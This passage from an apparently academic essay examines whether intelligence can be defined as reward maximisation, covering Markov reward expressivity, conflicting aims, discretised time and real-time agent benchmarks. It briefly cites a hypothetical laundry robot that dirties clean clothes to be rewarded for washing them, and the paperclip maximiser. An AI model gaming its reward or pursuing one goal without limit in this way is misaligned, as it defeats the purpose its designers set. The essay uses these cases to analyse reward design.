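where u(h) is the worth of a history h, and one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected u is higher. The discount can vary from step to step. If it is always 1, rewards simply add up; a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting; and a 0 closes an episode.

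The proof is short and starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that the first four conditions guarantee a u whose expected value matches the preferences. Bowling and colleagues set the worth of an empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the worth of step t alone. By the fifth condition, following t with h instead of nothing adds γ(t) times the worth of h, which gives the formula. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

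The energy limit shows how a sensible goal can fail. Suppose the owner of a taxi fleet wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 100 a day and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 150 but uses 12, so the owner prefers A. Plan C earns 50 and uses 6. If the owner tosses a coin each morning and runs C whenever it lands heads, running A on the other days earns 75 and uses 8 units a day on average, while running B on those days earns 100 and uses 9. Both combinations stay within the limit, so the owner now prefers B.

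No single reward can reproduce these preferences. If the reward is earnings minus a price for each unit of energy, A beats B only at a price above 25, while the coin-toss plan with B beats the one with A only at a price below 25. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on averages can break both independence and continuity. A fixed penalty for each day over the limit would satisfy the conditions, because each day could then be valued separately, but that is a different goal.

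The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often break such conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is fair, but the theorem still narrows the hypothesis from all goals to those that meet the five conditions.

The fifth condition also differs in kind from the others. Someone can break it without being irrational, for example by liking pasta and rice equally but not wanting the same dinner twice in a row. The two dinners are worth the same on their own, but rice is worth more after a night of pasta, and no factor turns a difference of zero into a positive one. Such a person can still meet the first four conditions, which are enough if the reward may depend on the past. The reward for a step is then the amount it adds to the worth of the whole history so far.

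### Always going the same way

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction. A circular corridor with several rooms is enough to show why no Markov reward can express this task. The agent can go left or right from each room, and the reward depends only on the room and the direction.

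Suppose that "left everywhere" and "right everywhere" are both optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value. Each takes the agent through every room. An optimal policy must be optimal from every room it reaches, because otherwise the agent could gain by switching to a better policy there. So in every room, going left and then continuing optimally gives the highest value available from that room, and so does going right.

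An agent could also follow any mixture of the two, such as going right in one room and left in all the others. If it follows the mixture for one step and then goes left everywhere, it still gets the highest value, because both directions are equally good for that step. The same reasoning applies if it follows the mixture for any number of steps first. With discounting, whatever happens after enough steps hardly affects the value, so following the mixture forever is optimal too. But the mixture in the example can make the agent shuttle between two rooms forever, so a Markov reward that makes both constant directions optimal also makes turning back optimal.

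Letting one direction be slightly better than the other doesn't help. If "right everywhere" is not optimal, a standard result shows that switching to left in just one room can improve it, and the improved policy mixes the two directions.

A Markov reward can't express the task in the circular corridor because the agent's position doesn't show which way it has been going. In an endless straight corridor, the position does show this, so a Markov reward can express the task by rewarding left moves to the left of the starting point, right moves to the right of it, and either move at the start.

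A dislike of risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it cares enough about avoiding variation in the total, it should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward makes this the best policy if the state doesn't record the first reward. Silver and colleagues' remark that rewards can represent attitudes to risk therefore needs the qualification that the state may have to record earlier rewards.

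Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, a single Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the policies within a set differed more from one another. They also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward whenever one exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random.

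Legg and Hutter avoid the limit with a single reward, because their environments can base rewards on the whole history. One of their examples rewards the agent at step k only if its action differs from the previous one. If the rule is reversed, so that the agent receives 2⁻ᵏ whenever it repeats its previous action, "left everywhere" and "right everywhere" each collect 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, and any policy that ever changes direction collects less. More generally, in a task of fixed length the environment can give no reward until the end and then give the worth of the whole history, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For such tasks, their framework needs only the four conditions of rational choice and a worth that a program can calculate.

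Bowling and colleagues note that a history-dependent reward may require a complete record of the past. Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can learn well from such rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Engineers often avoid these problems by adding the missing information, such as the direction of the last move, to the state. The problems matter less for a definition that ignores how much computing an agent needs. History-dependent rewards don't help the taxi owner, however, whose preferences violate one of the first four conditions.

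### Several conflicting aims

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number can't adequately represent several conflicting aims, such as an animal's need to eat, drink, avoid pain and reproduce. Silver and colleagues suggest weighting such aims and adding them up, but a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. The first offers 10 units of food and no water, the second 10 units of water and no food, and the third 4 units of each. If the weights add up to 1, the third place always scores 4, and at least one of the other two scores 5 or more. A weighted sum therefore never ranks the third place first, even though it is the only one with both food and water.

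This objection is sound for weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the animal's reward at the end of the day is the smaller of its two totals, the third place scores 4 and the others score 0. The reward then depends on everything the animal ate and drank that day, so computing it requires either a memory or a state that includes hunger and thirst.

Some goals can't be turned into a single number in any such way. Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic orderings, which rank options by one aim and use the next only to break ties, as in a dictionary. The parent who accepts no risk to a child for a dollar has preferences like this, which violate continuity. Few people live by such a rule, since parents accept a small risk when they drive their children to the cinema. If an agent faces only a finite number of choices, putting a large enough weight on safety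 leads to the same decisions as the rule.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is not the general case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. However, an agent with a list still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for trading the entries off. If that rule meets all five conditions, a single Markov reward would work just as well. Bowling and colleagues accept that several Markov rewards can express goals that one cannot, but reply that those goals always break at least one of the conditions. Whether that is a fault depends on the condition. Breaking transitivity is hard to defend, but wanting a varied diet also breaks one of the conditions and is clearly reasonable.

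Evidence from biology is harder to interpret. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different time scales, since pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. Even salt has several signals, from taste to the concentration of the blood. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, so it is not a universal reward. One region of the brain does appear to compare options on something like a common scale, but their relative values change, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

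Changing exchange rates are compatible with a single reward, because the reward for eating can depend on how hungry the animal is. The separate systems count against the idea that the brain contains one reward signal that all behaviour serves. Silver and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour "can be understood as" serving one reward, which is easier to defend but harder to test.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case when it comes to building machines. An agent that receives separate rewards for speed, energy use and safety can learn good policies for many trade-offs between them, and switch policies as soon as its owner's priorities change. It can also report which trade-off led to a bad decision. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that uses up every available resource to make paperclips, and call unlimited pursuit of a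 single reward inherently dangerous. These arguments suggest that designers would find it easier to specify several rewards, but they don't show that a single reward can't express the right goal.

### Selfish and short-sighted agents

Chen concludes that defining intelligence by external rewards, such as the treats in animal experiments, favours selfishness and short-sightedness. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could have their marshmallows at once or wait and get more. People usually think waiting shows more intelligence, but Chen argues that a reward-based definition overvalues greedy agents because they take the most they can at every stage.

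This confuses the largest reward at each step with the largest total reward. On Legg and Hutter's playground slide, for example, a short-sighted agent ends up with much less reward than one that climbs. A definition based on total reward ranks the climbing agent higher, unless it discounts later rewards very steeply.

Chen anticipates this answer and replies that a score based on the final outcome doesn't distinguish foresight from luck, since a child may end up with more marshmallows by mistake. The objection holds for a single trial, but a policy's value is an average over all possible outcomes. Legg and Hutter then average over many environments, and an agent that succeeds by luck in one will usually fail in others.

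In the formal definition, reward is only a score, and it can rise when someone else gets the marshmallow. The complaint about selfishness treats it as something the agent enjoys. Chen also imagines a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and so dirties clean ones to wash them again. Rewarding it for the number of clean clothes at the end of the day would remove that incentive. A badly chosen reward can still produce a harmful agent with a high score, but people also call a skilful fraudster intelligent.

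Chen is right on one point, that a score can depend on whether the person wants the reward. A child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly on the marshmallow test regardless of ability, and people playing a puzzle game may care more about enjoying it than about the score. Chen suggests assuming that everyone pursues the reward on offer. That makes scores comparable in theory, but a low score may still reflect a lack of interest.

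### A reward for doing whatever one does

Glukhov uses entrepreneurs and criminals to test the idea that people maximise reward. Most of the gain from an innovation goes to the rest of society, and a typical innovator can expect next to nothing, or even a small loss. Typical criminals earn less over their lives than they could have earned honestly. If money is the reward, neither group maximises it. A defender of the idea could add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the entrepreneur's reward. Glukhov replies that with enough additions, nobody can say what entrepreneurs are maximising or how they would know they are maximising it.

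Any agent that follows a fixed rule maximises some reward. If the reward is 1 for each step on which the agent does what the rule prescribes and 0 for any other action, the agent gets the highest possible reward at every step, in every environment. This is true of a squirrel, a broken thermostat and a program that prints the same letter forever, so knowing that an agent maximises some reward does not tell us how intelligent it is.

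Silver and colleagues accept that a reward can encode any behaviour in this way, so they base their hypothesis on plain rewards such as food. The hypothesis has content only if the reward can be identified independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. A designer can write the reward down before training, a biologist can measure hunger separately from foraging, and an observer can infer a reward from behaviour in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. If a squirrel forages to reduce hunger, for example, it should forage less after a meal. A reward for doing whatever the squirrel does gives no prediction, because nobody can state it until the squirrel has acted.

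Bowling and colleagues describe goals as preferences between histories rather than between policies for a related reason. An agent whose goal is simply to follow a certain policy only has to carry it out, which requires little intelligence, whereas an agent whose goal is a kind of outcome has to work out how to bring it about.

Legg and Hutter's measure mostly avoids the problem because it fixes all the environments and their rewards before anyone scores an agent. For any computable policy, the sum includes environments that reward an agent for following exactly that policy. But a complicated policy usually takes a long program to describe, so the environments that reward it have very little weight. An agent gains much from a tailor-made reward only if its behaviour is simple, or if someone has chosen a reference machine on which a short program describes that behaviour.

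### What current AI training shows

Developers train the leading AI systems mainly to predict human text, then improve them with reinforcement learning. In 2021, Silver and colleagues expected prediction alone to be insufficient. They argued that it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that imitation may be limited to what people already do. For instance, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

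In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) restate the case now that large language models exist. They grant that training on human data, followed by fine-tuning on experts' examples and preferences, has given these models "a sweeping level of generality". But they predict that the next agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. Sutton presented the same case in a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Amii, 2025).

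According to *Reading Notes of Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton also calls for "grounded" rewards, which arise from the environment itself rather than from people's judgements made in advance. Agents could then take steps that bring no immediate benefit but contribute to later success, which also answers Chen's worry about greed. According to the blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward*, Silver and Sutton propose two levels. A high-level objective represents what people want, and a lower-level reward selects and combines grounded signals to serve it. The blog essay objects that they don't explain how this would work, including which signal should take priority when two conflict. This is the problem of conflicting aims again, and it makes the choice of reward look more important than it did in the pebble example.

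The success of prediction counts against the strong view that agents can acquire broad abilities only by acting for reward. In this first stage, a model's guesses have no effect on the text it sees next, so it has no environment to act in, even if its prediction score is called a reward. Calling every training target a reward would also make the hypothesis trivial again. But the success of language models doesn't refute the hypothesis as an explanation of natural intelligence, because people wrote the text, and their abilities may have come from pursuing rewards.

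The second stage is evidence that reward is useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, credits reinforcement learning with the recent "reasoning" language models. But these systems had already learned a great deal from people before they received any reward, so their success can't show that reward alone would have been enough. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't depend on how an agent learned, so it is unaffected either way.

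A clearer test would leave out the human data, and Silver is now attempting this. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. Fortune (2026) describes the company as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned system that would learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, without pre-training or imitation.

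If such a system became broadly capable, it would be much better evidence for the conjecture about machines than any language model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues never guaranteed that learning from reward would be fast enough to be practical. Even success would need careful interpretation. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", and the people who build that world will put some of their own knowledge into it.

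## Whether continuous activity can be divided into separate actions

Someone making a sauce stirs it, watches its colour and turns down the heat, often at the same time. Legg and Hutter's framework represents this as an alternating series of single actions and single perceptions. They called such turn-taking "not a serious restriction" but gave no argument for that claim.

The framework assumes that the agent picks each action from a finite list, that time passes in steps, and that the environment doesn't change while the agent decides. None of these assumptions is literally true of cooking. Sampling actions and time finely deals with the first two fairly well. The third is a bigger problem, because the ranking of two agents can reverse when the environment changes while they decide.

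### Sampling a movement

A controller can divide its continuous movements into separate actions, much as a film divides a dance into 24 still pictures a second and viewers miss little in between. To steer a car, for example, it can choose an angle, hold it for a hundredth of a second and then choose again.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, calculated how closely such an agent follows one that adjusts its action continuously. They assumed that the world changes smoothly, at a rate that depends on its current state and on the agent's action. If each action lasts for a step of length δ, the gap between the two agents' paths after a time t is at most

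δ × (C/K) × e^(Kt),

where C and K are constants for the particular world and policy. Halving the step halves this limit. But the limit also grows exponentially with time. If K is 1 per second, it is about 22,000 times as large after ten seconds as at the start. So for any given stretch of activity some step is short enough, but this result doesn't guarantee that one step is short enough for every stretch. It is a worst case, however, and an agent that keeps correcting its errors will usually stay much closer.

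The finite list of actions is easier to defend. A steering wheel that turns 450 degrees each way has 9,001 positions if they are a tenth of a degree apart. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 settings for each has 10¹⁴ possible commands, which is far too many to try one by one but still finite. Even a short list is enough if the environment combines several symbols into one command. An agent whose actions are the ten digits can specify one of 1,000 angles in three steps. Legg and Hutter allow such environments, because the response can depend on the whole history. This method only works if nothing important happens before the third digit arrives.

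### How far ahead an agent looks

Step length matters more when later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of γ per step, an agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Legg and Hutter give the example of a factor of 0.95, which corresponds to about 20 steps. If an engineer shortens the steps without changing the factor, the agent still looks about 20 steps ahead, but those steps cover less time.

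| Length of step | Discount factor per step | Steps ahead | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.95 | 20 | 20 seconds |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.95 | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99949 | about 1,950 | about 19.5 seconds |

The driver in the second row reacts a hundred times as often as the one in the first, but has no reason to brake for a bend a second away. Tallec and colleagues avoid this by fixing the discount per second instead of per step. The factor for a hundredth of a second is then 0.95 to the power of 0.01, as in the last row. They also multiply each reward by the length of the step, because otherwise a hundred times as many rewards would add up to a hundred times the total. They proved that, with both corrections, the value of a policy converges to a limit as the steps get shorter.

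Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't need these corrections, since it limits the total reward instead of discounting it. But it doesn't specify how long a step lasts. In their playground slide example, where rewards halve at every step, nearly all the reward is available in the first ten steps, whether those take ten seconds or ten years.

### Why single actions stop mattering

In Q-learning and other methods that compare actions by their estimated values, Q(a) is the value of taking action a for one step and then following the policy. As steps get shorter, the values of different actions become almost equal, and correcting the discount doesn't prevent this.

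To see why, let V be the value of the current state. During a short step δ, action a earns a reward of r(a) × δ and changes the state by F(a) × δ, where F(a) is the speed and direction of the change. If V′ is the rate at which value rises as the state changes, the new state is worth about V + V′ × F(a) × δ. The discount applies equally to every action, so to a close approximation it drops out when one compares two of them:

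Q(a) − Q(b) ≈ δ × [r(a) − r(b) + V′ × (F(a) − F(b))].

The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on the step, so the difference shrinks in proportion to δ.

Suppose a cart's current position on a track has a value of 100, and the value rises by 2 for every metre to the right. The cart can move right or left at one metre a second, and both directions earn the same immediate reward. If it chooses a direction for a step of δ seconds, the values of the two choices differ by about 4δ, which is 4 for a one-second step and 0.04 for a step of a hundredth of a second. A learner whose estimates are typically wrong by 1 can tell which direction is better with the long step, but has little chance with the short one. As the step length approaches zero, the value of every action approaches the value of the state itself. Tallec and colleagues conclude that there is no Q-learning in continuous time.

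Their proof assumes that value changes smoothly from state to state, which isn't always true. A weak motor may be able to swing a pendulum straight up from some positions, while from others it has to swing the pendulum back first to gather speed. At the boundary between these positions, even a brief push can change the value significantly.

Agents commonly explore by occasionally taking a random action, which also works poorly when steps are short. If a walker tosses a coin a hundred times a second to decide between left and right, the moves nearly cancel out and it stays close to where it started. It explores much better if it keeps moving in each randomly chosen direction for a while.

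A fast agent can always do whatever a slower one does by repeating actions, so if an agent gets worse when its steps get shorter, the fault lies in how it learns. Researchers have found ways to correct this. In 1994 Leemon Baird proposed "advantage updating", which learns the value of the state separately from the differences between actions and divides those differences by the length of the step. In the cart example, dividing 0.04 by 0.01 gives 4 again. Kenji Doya (2000) removed the steps from the mathematics by writing the total reward as an integral over time and using a differential equation to describe how value must change along the path.

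Tallec and colleagues combined Baird's idea with neural networks, longer-lasting random pushes and a learning rate that shrinks with the step length. They compared this method with standard ones on five simulated control tasks, running each setting five times. It did reasonably well at all step lengths on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". The standard method got worse with shorter steps on the ant and on a running "cheetah", and its results on the pendulum became more erratic. The new method's performance on the cheetah may still have depended on step length, and the results for balancing a pole on a cart were too noisy to interpret.

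These results affect Legg and Hutter's definition less than they affect learning methods. The definition scores whole policies, and a policy's value approaches a sensible limit as actions get shorter, even though the difference in value between any two actions vanishes. The results do count against the idea that intelligence consists of a long series of individually good decisions. A skilled driver who sends a hundred steering commands a second would do almost as well if any one of them were wrong.

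### Actions of different lengths

Another solution is to let the agent choose between longer pieces of activity, which Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) called "options". An option consists of a set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when to stop. "Walk to the door", for example, ends when the agent reaches the door, however many steps that takes. When comparing options, the agent counts all the reward received during each one and discounts later reward according to how long the option lasts.

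In the cart example, an option of going right for one second is again worth about 4 more than an option of going left, even if the motor receives a new command every hundredth of a second. Sutton and Barto ask in an exercise whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals or choices of destination, and options suggest that they can be both, at different levels. Options are also closer than muscle commands to how people describe cooking, for example as chopping an onion or reducing a sauce.

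An agent that commits to a long action may react too late to something unexpected unless it can interrupt the action. Either someone has to decide where each action begins and ends, or the agent has to learn it. Options allow a continuous activity to be divided into meaningful units, though possibly in more than one correct way.

### When the world does not wait

A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but a car keeps moving while its driver thinks. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers often treated moving worlds like board games when training agents, either by pausing the simulator during each decision or by making sure that the decision took almost no time.

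In Ramstedt and Pal's alternative, the agent has exactly one step to choose an action, and the previous action continues during that step. Predicting what comes next therefore requires knowing both the state of the world and the action under way. They proved that adding this action to the state turns any real-time problem into an ordinary turn-based one. Conversely, a real-time world can contain chess or Go if its state records whose turn it is and nothing moves during the agent's turn.

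This partly supports Legg and Hutter. Their history-based environments already include worlds in which every action takes effect one step late, so the standard framework can describe a fixed delay exactly.

Even a delay that has been described can still hurt performance. Ramstedt and Pal found that a widely used learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, did worse on simulated control tasks when they ran them in real time. It had to learn from experience that each action would show its effects only later. They designed another method with this knowledge built in, which learned faster and earned more reward in the real-time versions. In four of the six tasks, it even did better in real time than Soft Actor-Critic did when the simulation paused for each decision. They attribute that result partly to a more efficient network design, so it doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

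A fixed delay of one step is also a mild case. Language models that reason before they answer can take many seconds, and the time varies between decisions. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this delay with RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models received text descriptions of the game and chose from the legal actions. While a model was thinking, the game either stopped or kept running with the last command still in force. The score measured progress from 0 to 100.

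Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model built for quick decisions that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. Even Jev was sometimes too slow. In one game of Snake, it chose to turn left while that was still safe, but its response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The snake had moved down another square before it turned, so the turn caused a fatal collision.

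Speed alone wasn't enough either. Several other fast models scored below 5, and the best model reached only 16.62. Slow reasoning was still useful between games, since Jev improved to 24.19 when GPT-6.1-sol studied its failures after each game and wrote instructions for later ones.

Much of the loss seems to come from training in an environment that pauses while the model chooses an action. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Frogger and Snake. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that the model produces one after another. The game moved on after a set number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. A model trained on paused games lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under the greatest time pressure, when the game moved every 50 tokens.

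At this speed, the model trained on paused games scored 0.02 on the kinds of Snake task used in training. Training on running games raised this to 0.55. Adding new observations while the model was still reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the pressure during training raised it to 0.85. On a kind of task not used in training, the same changes raised the score from 0.01 to 0.60. A model that acted without reasoning scored no worse under pressure, but its score was low at every speed.

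This evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, but it shows that reward itself is not at fault. The successful agents also learned by maximising reward, in steps, from an environment that returned observations. The difference was that their environment kept running while they chose their actions. Engineers can also reduce the delay without making each decision faster. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) proposes running several slow computations at once with staggered starts, so that together they produce actions more often than any one could alone.

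### Whether thinking time belongs in the definition

The change in the agents' ranking in RealtimeBench is the important result for a definition of intelligence, because it means that the choice between a paused and a running world can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. If that choice only lowered every score, it would hardly matter to a measure that compares agents.

Legg and Hutter's formula corresponds to the paused case, because it ignores how long the agent takes to apply its policy. They did argue that an intelligent agent should learn as quickly as the problem allows, since trying a vast number of solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. But they count this speed in steps, so an agent that learns a task in five steps can outscore one that needs ten, even if it thinks for a year before each step.

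Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes limited time part of his definition of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines it as the capacity to adapt while "operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This means that the system has limited processing capacity, works in real time, and is open to tasks nobody prepared it for. In real time, new tasks can arrive at any moment, and a correct solution may become worthless if it comes too late.

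Legg and Hutter called adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that every intelligence test has a stated or implied time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is essentially what AIXI does. Wang accepts that the two definitions are about different problems, and doesn't call Legg and Hutter's false.

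Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, which is reasonable when a slow agent only uses more electricity. In a game that keeps running while the agent computes, slowness also loses points. Speed should then affect the score, by their own principle that only performance matters, but it can't affect the score in their formula.

The formula could account for speed if one symbol meant "no action yet", as in Schneider and colleagues' games. A slow machine would send this symbol on most steps and collect less reward. But then someone has to decide how long a step lasts. Both GPT-6.1-sol and Jev would normally answer within a one-minute step, but usually only Jev would answer within a one-second step. Like the choice of a reference machine, the choice of step length can reverse a ranking.

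Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test for any kind of subject deals with the problem in practice. It is an "anytime" test, meaning that the examiner can stop it at any moment, and its score becomes more reliable the longer it runs. It starts with simple environments and short time limits and makes both more demanding as it goes on, to suit both very slow and very fast subjects. The examiner doesn't have to choose a single time scale in advance, but scoring the test still requires weighing success at one scale against success at another.

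Wang's definition also has drawbacks. It treats a constant ability as the opposite of intelligence, so a fixed program isn't intelligent however well and quickly it plays. It also implies that a machine with enough time and knowledge for every task it faced wouldn't need intelligence. By Carnap's four criteria, which Wang uses to judge definitions, this definition is closer than Legg and Hutter's to how people judge one another under pressure, but it is less exact because it has no formula for comparing systems.

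### Perception, movement and the rewards of a fly

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reject reward-based definitions more thoroughly, arguing that they are too weak to describe even an insect. They say that perception is active and purposeful, as when a predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, and that "the static variable" for the environment captures none of this. They also object that adding up rewards step by step can't account for the irregular rewards of real life, and that no such scheme could even define a sequence of rewards like a fruit fly's.

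Parts of this objection misread the formula. The symbol μ is fixed only in the sense that the rules of a game are fixed, so the surroundings can still change at every step and respond to the agent. For example, an environment might contain prey that runs for cover when a predator comes too close and that the predator sees only if it turns its head the right way. Turning its head earns no reward by itself but gives the predator information that helps it earn reward later. This is active perception, at least in terms of behaviour. Wang makes a similar mistake in writing that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. The actions can change what happens in the environment, though not its underlying rules.

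Landgrebe and Smith also object that real rewards are non-Markovian, but Legg and Hutter's rewards can be too. The sum includes environments where the agent fails, though Landgrebe and Smith take it to cover only those the agent can handle, such as the board games that DeepMind's program AlphaZero can play. They describe the standard view as requiring the most reward for the least computation, but K measures the complexity of the environment, not the agent's computation. They also say that simple environments can't contribute much because an agent can solve them in a few steps. These environments have the greatest weight, however, and one can give the maximum total reward in its first step.

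The claim about the fruit fly is false if taken literally. Anyone with a record of a fly's rewards, however irregular, could rescale them and write a program that returns the same numbers. Landgrebe and Smith's deeper reason, which is the main argument of their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), is that living things are non-ergodic, so past samples are a poor guide to their future.

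A more modest version of the objection is harder to answer. Biologists can measure a fly's hunger or count its offspring, but they have no instrument that gives a single number for how good its situation is at each moment. The formula can define intelligence without this number, because the definition depends only on how well the fly would do in environments that already have rewards. But using the formula to explain how flies came to behave as they do requires either the number or a good reason to think that one exists.

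The formula also gives the natural world very little weight. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a realistic meadow would surely need a much longer program. An agent's ability to survive in a meadow therefore has almost no direct effect on its score. The skills it needs there may well raise its score, but only by helping it in simpler environments. This supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that the definition is remote from animal life, although the remoteness comes from the weights, not from adding up rewards.

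### Brooks's robots and Watt's governor

Landgrebe and Smith prefer a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted to build robots that could "move around in dynamic environments" and sense their surroundings well enough to stay alive and reproduce. This standard doesn't require dividing activity into steps, scoring it at every moment, or defining human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith note that even a machine with the intelligence of an ant would be very useful if people could set its goals.

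As a definition of intelligence, however, Brooks's standard is both too broad and too narrow. It would count many bacteria as intelligent, because they swim, sense chemicals around them and reproduce. Legg and Hutter had already warned that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. The standard would also exclude a person who can't move, whatever that person could think or say. It has no degrees, so it can't be used to tell whether a crow is more intelligent than an ant. It works better as a goal for engineers, which is how Brooks presented it.

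The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1995) objected to steps for a different reason, comparing two ways to keep a steam engine turning at a steady speed while its load and steam pressure vary. One device could measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. In James Watt's governor, the engine spins a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and, through a linkage, partly close the valve. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, so there is no cycle of separate steps, and the governor never measures or calculates anything. Van Gelder suggested that thinking might be more like Watt's governor than like a computer program.

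This is a good objection to the idea that a mind must work through a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting, but a much weaker objection to a definition based on results. An observer can record the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine a thousand times a second and score the governor by how steady it keeps the speed. A device that calculated a correction each time would get the same score if it kept the speed equally steady. An observer can therefore measure the governor's performance accurately by dividing its activity into steps, even though its mechanism doesn't work in steps.

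### A simulated fly and real robots

Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) built a detailed physical simulation of a fruit fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make it walk and fly. The networks sent commands to the body in short, separate steps and received a reward after each. The resulting movements looked much like those of real flies, so neither dividing the activity into steps nor summing the rewards prevented realistic movement.

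The reward for walking and flying, however, depended mainly on how closely the simulated body followed the recorded movements of real flies, so the researchers didn't need to know what a fly finds rewarding. The result counters the claim that stepwise rewards can't capture insect movement, but it doesn't show which rewards guide a living fly. Landgrebe and Smith also say that such agents can't adapt as ants do, for example, when they colonise a house. The simulation doesn't test this, because the simulated fly didn't have to find food, choose a mate or escape from a predator.

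Recent robots also provide evidence that separate commands can produce fluent movement. In February 2025 the robotics company Figure described Helix, a controller for humanoid robots that combines two neural networks. The slower one interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times a second. The faster one sends new positions to the robot's upper body, including individual fingers, 200 times a second. The robot appears to move continuously and doesn't have to stop while the slower network computes its next output. Helix learned from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, not from reward, so its success isn't evidence that fluent movement comes from maximising a reward.

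## Episodes, single lifetimes and the adding up of reward

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence shares its vocabulary with reinforcement learning, but it has no episodes, while most reinforcement learning experiments do. In each environment the agent lives one endless life, and the environment is never reset. Schmidhuber's overview of 75 years of AI research, *2006* (2007), describes intelligence in a similar way, for a robot with "just one life" and no repeatable trials. The robot's life can end, however, and it may not know when, so it can collect more reward by staying alive longer.

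An environment can still contain something that looks like an episode, such as a chess game that starts from a fresh board. But the reset happens within the agent's life, and the agent remembers the earlier games.

Episodes come from the practice of reinforcement learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most standard test environments, such as Atari video games, are episodic. Researchers often interrupt and restart even environments that would naturally continue, such as Minecraft. Restarting is convenient because each episode gives an independent sample of the reward that a policy collects. Bowling and Elelimy object that the real world has no resets, since nobody can return to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

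### Where resets come back

Resets do return in the calculation of Υ, although no agent goes through them. Υ adds up an agent's value over all environments, and the agent starts each one with an empty history, so it can't use in one environment what it learned in another. The value is also an average over all possible histories, as if the agent could live the same life many times with different luck.

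This causes little trouble for programs, because a tester can restore a program to its starting state, as Legg and Veness did when they ran each sampled environment twice. A tester can't do this with a person, so someone tested in a hundred environments carries lessons from each to the next. Legg and Hutter say a good test of human intelligence should be repeatable, meaning that people shouldn't do much better if they retake it soon afterwards, but a test of learning should detect improvement with experience.

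The formula also starts from an empty history, but an adult being tested already has decades of experience. One can treat that experience as part of the person's policy, but then the score measures education as well as the ability to learn.

### Ways of adding up reward

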